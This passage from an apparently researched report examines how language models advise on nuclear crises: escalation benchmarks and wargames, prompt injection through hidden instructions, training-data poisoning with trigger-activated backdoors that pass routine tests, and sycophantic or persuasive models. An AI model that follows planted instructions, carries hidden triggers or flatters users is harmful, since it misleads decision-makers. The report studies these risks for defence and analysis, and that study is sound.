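The researchers put each of the nine nuclear-armed states into otherwise identical escalation scenarios. On average across the eight models, 31 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. The average was 20 percent for Pakistan, 17 percent each for Russia and France, 14 percent for Britain, 12 percent for China, and 11 percent each for India and Israel. GLM had the widest gap, with 55 percent for North Korea and 13 percent for the United States.

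Jensen and colleagues decline to call this apparent prejudice against North Korea bias because they have no neutral standard to measure it against. Some of the differences match what governments say about their own weapons. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. In a small sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned the pledge.

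Doctrine can't be the whole explanation, because the United States has the lowest rate and has never made such a pledge. It has the world's strongest conventional forces and so has less need of nuclear threats, which could explain some of the gap. The scenarios may also be less alike than they look, because the same sentence can describe a much more desperate situation for one country than for another. Losing half its nuclear weapons would leave North Korea with a few dozen at most, while the United States would still have well over a thousand.

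By contrast, Elbaum and Panter report that an earlier benchmark by Jensen and other colleagues gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios and found them most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain. The benchmark covered crises and interventions in general, whereas the newer figures count only nuclear options. A model could well be quick to recommend conventional force for the United States but slow to recommend nuclear threats.

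American analysts will usually ask a model what North Korea is going to do rather than what it should do. If models also connect North Korea with nuclear threats when they forecast, they could overstate the danger in the assessments that reach a president. The benchmark didn't test forecasts, so this is only a possibility, but a command could easily check it by swapping country names in its own questions.

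Pressure in the prompt had less effect than the country's name. In some prompts, the researchers wrote that analysts saw a threat to national survival and that some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 points each for GPT and GLM. It made no clear difference for the other five models.

### Models as national leaders

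In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play leaders instead of advisers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, with each side commanding a fictional nuclear power. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, which ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

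Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95 percent of games and escalation to threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The first figure may be slightly too high. Payne ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike and counts everything from the limited strike upward as tactical use, so a player who made the larger threat without firing anything would be included. The counts also appear to include random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one.

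All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that an accident then escalated. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

GPT-5.2 escalated to the level of tactical nuclear use more often, and won more often, when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it reached that level in one of six appearances and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six times. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained under one kind of time pressure may be dangerous under another.

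A deadline effect is plausible and would matter a great deal for nuclear advice, where time is usually short, but the deadline may not have caused the whole change. The games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, intelligence reports said that the enemy was about to launch and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the destruction of the regime. Any sensible player might have been more aggressive in those games, even without a deadline. The best evidence that time pressure matters comes from a contest over mineral rights, in which national survival was not at stake. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear strikes in both of its games there, but two games are a very small sample.

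The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. Whichever side chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne finds it remarkable and somewhat alarming that no model chose any of the eight available concessions. But conceding would normally have meant losing territory to the other player, so the models may just have been playing to win.

Playing a leader differs from advising one. One of the two leaders' character sheets described him as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so a model that behaved recklessly in his place may have been playing the part well. Payne points out that each model played both leaders and kept its own distinct style. This is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but much weaker evidence of what any of them would recommend to a real president.

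The predictions may be more relevant, since a real adviser would also forecast an adversary's next move. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. That margin is generous, because 50 points on Payne's scale separate a border incursion from all-out conventional war.

GPT-5.2 also tended to overestimate its opponents' restraint, while Gemini tended to overestimate their aggression. Some of the worst errors came just before a nuclear attack. In one game, Gemini's assessment included a warning that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but its forecast was only another threat. A president given just the forecast, without the full assessment, would have missed that warning.

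### A strike that always wins

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a conversation changes the advice models give. The models advised a country called Alpha in a ten-round board game against a country called Beta. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Launching them would destroy Beta and win the game immediately, with no possible retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win and said nothing about civilians or ethics. The first nine rounds were the same every time, so the model made only the final decision.

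The scenario had three versions, in which Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta, or already certain to win. Each percentage below comes from 30 runs.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
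| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Claude models launched much less often in Japanese, and so did Gemini Pro when the strike was unnecessary. Four other models, from Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, launched most of the time in every language and showed no comparable drop in Japanese.

In a follow-up test, Touchent varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. When the question was in English and the model was told to reason in English, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs in which Alpha was already winning. Telling it to reason in Japanese instead lowered the rate to 37 percent. A Japanese question with English reasoning gave 80 percent, which was not a statistically significant drop from 93. With both in Japanese, the rate was 7 percent.

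Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons puts more emphasis on their victims, and that models draw on that writing when they reason in Japanese. Claude's Japanese reasoning did often mention moral costs and civilian deaths. Even in English, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. But Gemini Pro also launched less in Japanese, and it explained only that the strike was unnecessary. The cause remains a guess because nobody outside the companies can check the training text.

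The paper's title recommends asking in Japanese, but this would be a poor safety measure because it made no difference for most of the models. Other languages sometimes made launches more common. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini Pro launched in 53 percent of runs in English and in every run in French and Portuguese. When the two sides were level, Claude Opus never launched in English but launched in 30 percent of runs in Portuguese. Touchent did not test Russian, Chinese, Korean, Hindi, Urdu or Hebrew, so an English-language safety test is very weak evidence of what a model would recommend to officials in Moscow or Beijing.

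### One model, three results

All three of the 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2. When it advised real countries and had five options, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers. When it played a national leader with a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear strikes every time. As an adviser in a board game against a defenseless opponent, it launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version and language.

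GPT-5.2's highest and lowest rates both came from experiments that cast it as an adviser, so that role alone isn't enough to make a model cautious. The board game had no retaliation, no named victims and no goal except winning, which removed most of the reasons not to launch and made it unlike any real nuclear decision. Touchent adopted the game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

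These refusals depend heavily on wording. Touchent got every model to answer by calling the decision a move in an academic game. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, which described real countries in a nuclear crisis, the eight models refused only six times in about 380,000 answers.

A launch rate from one of these experiments is therefore a poor guide to what a model would recommend to a president. A real staff would give the model classified reports, ask follow-up questions and have it draft options in free text, and none of the three experiments did that. The experiments are more useful for finding out what can change the advice, such as the country's name, the language of the reasoning or asking again. Those effects could well appear in a real system, though their size would differ.

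The models tested are also dated. By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which makes GLM, had all released newer ones, which might be more or less restrained. Touchent's results for the three Claude models show that it is risky to predict a model's behavior from its brand name. When the two sides were level, Opus never launched in English, Haiku did so in a third of runs, and Sonnet in 93 percent.

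### Making the advice less escalatory

Elbaum and Panter think calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They ran Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in a version of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues. They lowered the model's temperature in some games and added fewer than 50 words of instructions in others, and ran ten games for each setting.

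| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.4 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.3 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to plan how to balance goals and risks | 4.6 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.8 | 57% |

These small changes had large effects. The instruction to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions. Without it, each nation took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across all ten games. The drop to zero is encouraging, but six is a small number, and a few unusual games could account for much of the difference.

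The study tested only one model, which was far less capable than those a government would likely use. Elbaum and Panter regard this as a hard test, since a model with little safety training should be more difficult to restrain. But the test may also have been easy, because a model that escalates partly at random can improve a lot when a lower temperature makes it less random. Lowering the temperature also doesn't make different models agree, as the earlier benchmark by Jensen and other colleagues found large differences between models at a temperature of 0.

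Telling a model to think before it answers can make it more likely to launch. When Touchent instructed Claude Sonnet to write out all of its analysis in English, its launch rate in the game it was already winning rose from 40 to 93 percent. The instructions that worked for Elbaum and Panter told the model to think about reducing risk, but Touchent didn't tell it what to think about, and the game's only stated goal was to win.

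A model that escalates less does not necessarily give better advice. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a model that recommended surrender in every crisis would score very well on escalation. Most people would accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for restraint on nuclear use, but a model that always played down the danger when advising on whether to disperse bombers or warn an ally could leave a country unprepared.

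The same method could also push a model toward escalation. If 50 words about de-escalation can cut the score by more than half, a passage of the same length about showing resolve might raise it by a similar amount.

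## How an adversary could manipulate the advice

If a few dozen words of instructions can make a language model more or less warlike, an adversary has an obvious reason to insert its own words into what the model reads. The difference between manipulated advice and a mistake is intent. Suppose a model relies on a false story on a website and wrongly reports that a rival has taken warheads out of storage. The report is a mistake if a careless blogger wrote the story, but it is manipulated advice if someone wrote the story hoping the model would pick it up.

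Armies deceived analysts long before AI. In 1944 the Allies used dummy tanks and fake radio traffic to persuade the Germans that the main invasion of France would come at Calais. Deceiving software is different mainly because an attacker with a copy of the model, or of a similar one, can privately test thousands of forgeries and keep the one that works best. The forgery can also depend on details that a person would never notice. And one tampered model can simultaneously mislead every agency that uses it, whereas human analysts in different agencies might disagree.

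### What an attacker might want

An attacker's most obvious aim is to raise a false alarm, making the victim believe that an attack is coming or has begun. An attacker might instead want to create false calm, so that the victim misses a real threat. The best-known case of false calm is Stuxnet, malware that targeted a nuclear plant rather than a weapons system. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009, replaying recordings of normal readings to the operators while it did so.

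An attacker can also try to change which option a system recommends, and a small change in its estimates may be enough. If a system recommends action when its estimated chance of attack exceeds 60 percent, raising the estimate from 58 to 62 percent reverses the advice. A later investigation would find an error of four points, which is common in forecasting systems.

Finally, an attacker may want people to lose confidence in a system that works. In Tao Burga's experiment, one unreasonable warning seems to have eliminated the adviser's influence, which was fortunate because its later advice was also wrong. With a good adviser, one planted mistake could make users ignore a true warning. A believable public claim to have broken into the system could have a similar effect, even if it were false.

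### Ways in, and what isolation would stop

A common proposal for protecting nuclear systems is to "air gap" them, or disconnect them from outside networks. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop suggested this to keep AI agents from spreading between systems. Air gapping would help more against some kinds of manipulation than others.

| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | What isolating the nuclear network would stop |
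| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | Something for the sensor to see | Nothing, because a sensor has to observe the outside world |
| Reports and forged media | Someone who will pass the forgery on | Very little |
| Open sources that a model reads | The ability to publish online | Direct reading of the web, but not summaries from outside the network |
| Training data | The ability to publish online, or access to a developer's data | Nothing, if the model learned from the data before it was installed |
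| Suppliers and software | A foothold in a company that builds or updates the system | Remote control after installation, but not code that arrives in an update |
| Instructions hidden in documents | A way to get a document in front of the model | Only documents that nobody brings in |

The table covers the nuclear network itself, but Shanahan warns that manipulation in one system could spread to others connected to it. Isolating the last computer in the chain does not keep out a false assessment that an officer types into it.

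Researchers got image-recognition software to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few stickers on it. A person would still have seen a stop sign. No one has publicly demonstrated a similar attack on a missile-warning satellite, and faking the heat of a large rocket would be much harder. Software that looks for missile launchers in satellite photographs is probably an easier target.

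Forged statements have already reached senior officials in nuclear states. In December 2016 Pakistan's defense minister responded to an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. More sophisticated forgeries aren't always more convincing. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender, but few people believed it, partly because his government had warned that one might appear and he denied it almost at once.

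AI could make such forgeries harder to catch even when it isn't used to create them. If software transcribes a forged recording and then reduces the transcript to one line of a summary, leaders who read the summary won't hear the odd pause or wrong accent that would have revealed the forgery. Leaders may also examine a forged threat less closely than a forged reassurance if they assume by default that an adversary is hostile and deceptive. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop listed this assumption, known as "inherent bad faith", among the biases most relevant to nuclear crises.

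### False stories on the open web

Much of the evidence about open sources concerns the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish huge quantities of pro-Russian propaganda. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* suggests that the network may be intended for chatbots as well as people, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers.

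A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. The researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claim, and 8 percent cited the Pravda network, usually while casting doubt on it. Nearly all those citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers therefore blame deliberate manipulation less than "data voids", subjects with little reliable information. They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions.

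This is reassuring for the general public but less so for intelligence staff, whose work involves asking obscure questions. There may be no reliable public source on which trucks left a particular missile base last night, so an attacker who publishes three false reports could supply most of what a model finds. Lawfare describes how a planted story can fill such a gap once enough fringe sites have repeated it. The dispute over whether grooming or data voids are the better explanation concerns what Russia has achieved so far, and a nuclear analyst would face the same problem either way.

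### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is more worrying than tampering with websites that a model searches, because a government can block a website but can't easily remove what a model has already learned. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase, called a trigger, appeared.

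One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

Planting gibberish with 250 web pages doesn't show that the same number could make a nuclear adviser recommend war. Gibberish is simple to plant and easy to notice. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behavior, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about the most advanced models. The researchers also didn't test whether the behavior would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened the planted behavior. Anthropic adds that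 an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into the training data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) answered some of these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned models to take a harmful action instead of producing gibberish, then put them through realistic later training on clean data. The harmful behavior survived, more strongly in larger models. On 93 percent of test prompts with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model took the attacker's chosen action at least once in 32 attempts. This trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally in the victim's own files, so the attacker would not have to deliver it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger, so routine testing would probably have missed the problem.

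The largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The main tests also used roughly 240 times as much poison as the 250 documents in the 2025 study contained. It made up 0.1 percent of the training text, or about 100 million tokens (fragments of words). Hu and colleagues still saw a much weaker effect at 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 2025 study.

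A planted preference seems less durable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented comments that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With the most invented comments, their largest model favored the promoted company 72 percent of the time before it was trained as an assistant, compared with 53 percent for a model that hadn't seen the comments. Assistant training shrank this 19-point gap to under 3 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Perhaps later training on ordinary conversations overwrites a general preference but not a behavior that appears only with a trigger.

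Graf and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could get text into training data through the public comment sections of 0.13 percent of web pages, after allowing for pages without comments, text lost in collection and the developers' quality filters. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get text from 250 of them into the data. That would be a lot of work for one person but not for an automated campaign. The researchers simulated the process rather than posting on live sites.

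Some state propaganda has reached the archives that developers use to train models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, up from 37 a year earlier. Given the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, one of Meta's models reproduced the rest almost word for word. But the same model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is true in the sense that it contains propaganda. But a model's ability to recite an article doesn't show that the article changes the advice it gives.

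A planted falsehood can affect a model's direct answers much more than decisions that rely on the model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about national capitals. When asked directly, the models favored the false answer at least 96 percent of the time. But in a game where a fixed rule used the models' answers to yes-or-no questions to pick a city, it picked the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

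The second experiment is closer to an intelligence briefing. It used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when police had actually charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on these posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. They also mentioned arson arrests in seven of nine public briefings. The models often repeated the false story without the false number, so a staff officer who checked only the figures in such a briefing might find nothing wrong.

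### Suppliers and hidden instructions

An attacker could also tamper with an AI system through one of its suppliers, instead of relying on a planted web page. In 2020 hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The US Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, found the code on its business networks but said that it had not reached its essential national security functions.

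That is some evidence that isolation helps, though it's hard to know how far the hackers were trying to get. But Natanz was isolated too, and Stuxnet probably got in on a portable drive. Neither case involved AI, but an AI system gives suppliers one more thing to get wrong. Souly and colleagues found that a small number of poisoned examples also worked when added in the later stage of training, where contractors often supply the data. An intruder at one contractor could therefore do a lot of damage without planting anything on the public web.

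An adversary can hide commands in a document that a language model will read, a technique called prompt injection. The model may follow them because it receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts are commands. In 2025 journalists found that some researchers had put instructions in their papers, invisible to human readers, telling AI reviewers to praise the work. The same year, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a company's private data by putting instructions in an email.

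Isolating a model that summarizes intelligence offers limited protection against manipulation, because the model is useless without documents from outside. Some of the most valuable documents, such as captured plans and intercepted messages, were written by the adversary.

### A third party in a crisis

On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, Pakistan's president took a call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert. The real minister denied making the threat when the US secretary of state reached him. Pakistani press reports later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant phoning from prison.

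In a hypothetical crisis between two invented nuclear states, Norland and Esteria, a militant group tries something similar. It wants Norland to attack Esteria, so it first breaks into the software that processes Norland's satellite data and adds missiles that don't exist. The crisis has already raised the chance of an attack on Norland to 1 in 100, and Norland's sensors each catch 99 percent of attacks and give false alarms 0.1 percent of the time. The satellite alarm raises the estimate to 91 percent. Real missiles would soon come into view of Norland's radar, but the radar shows nothing, so the estimate falls to 9 percent. Checking the warning against a second kind of sensor exposes the tampering, unless the group has also reached the radar data or the software that combines it with the satellite data.

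The group then tries again without touching any sensor. Esteria has moved its missile launchers out of their bases, as a frightened country might do to protect them. Norland's satellites correctly detect the move, and its radio intercepts confirm it. The group releases a forged recording of an Esterian general ordering a strike, fake posts from soldiers' families and an invented news story about hospitals preparing for casualties. Norland's language model combines all of this into a paragraph concluding that Esteria is about to attack. The radio intercepts make this paragraph look more reliable because they confirm the one part that is true.

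Suppose Norland's analysts had put the chance that Esteria was preparing an attack at 5 percent. They think each of the three items is ten times as likely to appear before a real attack as at other times. One item would raise their estimate to 34 percent. If the model treats all three as independent, the estimate rises to 98 percent, even though one forger made them all.

Now suppose the analysts allow for forgery. They think a genuine recording would leak before 10 percent of real attacks, and that an innocent one would be mistaken for an attack order in 1 percent of other crises. They also see a 20 percent chance that someone would plant a fake in any crisis like this one. The recording then raises their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 5 to 7 percent. That estimate depends mostly on the chance of forgery, which no radar or satellite can measure. Norland could learn more by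 finding out where the recording came from, or by calling Esteria.

Allowing for forgery means that a genuine recording would also raise the estimate only to 7 percent. A group that became known for good forgeries could therefore make Norland ignore a real warning.

### Would a nuclear state do this?

A state that makes its rival's screens show incoming missiles risks provoking a nuclear attack on itself. This gives states a strong reason not to try it, and there is no public evidence that any state has.

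The restraint is weaker before any missiles are thought to be in the air. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces so that Soviet leaders would notice and fear what he might do about Vietnam. Fischer's study for the CIA describes American bombers in the early 1980s flying toward Soviet airspace and turning away at the last moment. In both cases Washington wanted to frighten Moscow without attacking. It used real aircraft rather than forged evidence, but a government prepared to take that risk might also be prepared to plant a false report. It would have to believe that it could control how frightened its rival became, a kind of belief that Pogrebna and Paul's participants called the illusion of control.

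An adversary would be more tempted to create false calm. A state planning a first strike would want it, but so might one that only wanted to move its launchers to safety without causing alarm. If Norland discovered that Esteria had blinded Norland's warning software, it could not tell whether Esteria was hiding a precaution or a first strike, and would have good reason to assume the worst. Even the discovery of spying could raise this fear, since an intruder who can read warning data may also be able to change it.

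Undermining a rival's confidence in its own warnings could also either lower or raise the risk of nuclear war. Leaders who distrust an alarm may wait for more evidence, which is safer for everyone. But if they fear that their system will miss a real attack, they may let lower-level officers launch weapons, or they may automate part of the launch process, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

A cautious state would probably most want to shift the advice toward backing down, because success would make war less likely in the short run. But this would be hard to do reliably. The experiments with planted preferences and false facts changed models' choices only slightly, and the attacker would have to push the advice in the right direction in a crisis it couldn't foresee.

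A third party may have none of these reasons for restraint. A militant group may want a war between two states it hates, and a weaker ally may exaggerate a threat to bring a nuclear power in on its side. Neither would necessarily expect to be hit by the missiles. Such attackers are less likely to be able to reach a warning satellite or a defense supplier, but forged recordings and false web pages are cheap to make. These are also the attacks a second sensor is least likely to detect.

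## Persuasion, flattery and the framing of options

Advice can steer a leader even when nobody has tampered with it. A language model may produce persuasive arguments, agree too readily, or set out the options so that one of them looks sensible, even if every sentence in the briefing is true.

Some of this influence is welcome. If an adviser calms the president by pointing out that a suspected missile is moving too slowly to be one, the president has changed their mind for a good reason. The argument would have failed if the object had been moving faster. But a long list of points, a compliment or a frightening comparison can persuade just as well when the advice is wrong.

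Participants in the experiments on persuasion and flattery discussed British policy, quarrels with friends, number puzzles and money, not nuclear decisions. The results show how models can influence people in general, but not how strongly they would influence a president.

### Arguing faster than people can check

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 0-to-100 scale, chatted with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive AI models moved opinions by about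 13 points relative to that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win a £1,000 prize. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They then moved opinions by 9.7 points, still about four points less than the AI.

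The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

The number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. This evidence is weaker than the comparison with debaters, because there were only 13 groups and slowing the AI down changed the length, speed and content of its messages together. But it suggests that much of the influence would have remained even if the facts had been wrong.

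The researchers instructed the models to persuade people by giving them information. A briefing tool also provides information, though normally without instructions to persuade. Its task becomes much more like the one in the study when an officer asks it to justify a recommendation it has already made.

A president would probably be less exposed to AI persuasion than the staff. The human debaters in the experiment typed about 34 words a minute, and people speak about four times as fast, so a general talking to the president wouldn't be at the same disadvantage. An analyst who spends an afternoon typing questions to a model is in a situation much closer to that of the experiment's participants. Knowing the subject may not help the analyst much, since the AI's lead was only slightly smaller among better-informed participants (5.4 points, against 7.0 among the less informed).

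The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading might help with a war plan, which officials can reconsider later, but not in a crisis that could be over within the hour.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence, compared with a group that had discussed something else. This shows that the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, but giving away a few pence is an easy decision.

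### When agreement feels like evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases on average.

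The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either supported or criticized their behavior. Compared with those who were criticized, those who got support rated themselves about 25 percent higher on being in the right and about 10 percent lower on willingness to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the model more. This could matter in a standoff, where one side often has to back down first, though settling a personal quarrel is very different from standing down bombers. The experiment had no neutral model, so it's hard to tell whether the support or the criticism caused these differences.

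A model can also mislead people without flattering them, by choosing evidence that fits what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind a set of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as the next example, it fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't show the person that the guess is wrong.

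After three rounds with an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 percent of participants had found the rule, and average confidence had risen by 5 points out of 100. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 percent found it and average confidence fell by 57 points. With a chatbot instructed to flatter, 11.8 percent found it, which was no worse than with the ordinary one. The choice of examples therefore probably did more harm than any praise did.

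Batista and Griffiths explain this with Bayes' rule, which also gives the chance that an alarm is real. A report that is twice as likely before an attack as during an exercise should double the odds of an attack, but only if such a report would have been harder to find during an exercise. If a model searches for whatever fits the user's theory, it will usually find something whether or not an attack is coming, so the odds should hardly change.

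In a hypothetical case, 100 analysts look at the same missile launchers. The evidence supports a 20 percent chance of an attack and an 80 percent chance of an exercise, so 20 analysts pursue the attack theory and 80 the exercise theory. A model gives each analyst five genuine reports that fit their theory, each twice as likely under that theory as under the other. If the analysts treat the reports as a fair sample, the first group goes from 20 to 89 percent sure of an attack, and the second from 80 to 99 percent sure of an exercise. Nearly everyone has become very confident, but the group as a whole has learned nothing, and its average estimate of the chance of an attack has barely moved, from 20 to about 18 percent.

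### Why sycophantic advice can still help

The best evidence against this worry is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding.

The AI was clearly sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average and made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the AI would push people further in the direction they already favored.

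The likely explanation is that a one-sided answer can still contain something the user hadn't thought of. In the number puzzle, the chatbot could keep supplying examples that fit the guess, and participants had no other source of evidence. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the AI gave some arguments against the user's view, which may have been the ones the user most needed. A version instructed to be more sycophantic lost much of this benefit, but it still didn't make people more extreme than having no AI did.

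The pattern is similar in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, but models deliberately made sycophantic or challenging sometimes did.

A leader may be harder to help than these participants, who had little reason to defend their first guess about an investment puzzle they had just seen. A president may have spent years arguing that an adversary only understands force. The groups in the European Leadership Network's simulation tended to disregard AI output that contradicted them. If a president does the same, the few opposing arguments that make a sycophantic model useful will have little effect.

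Making a model less agreeable also has a drawback, though it can improve accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary model with versions instructed to be more sycophantic or more objective. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version was accurate 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the most sycophantic one 9 percent.

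But when 200 people discussed policy with these models, they found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. It was more likely than the ordinary model to reduce their confidence, which may be what a leader needs before an irreversible decision. The researchers found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, though with about 50 people per version they could easily have missed one. If a command chose its software by asking officers which version they liked, it would probably reject the one that best resisted pressure.

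### Who writes the menu

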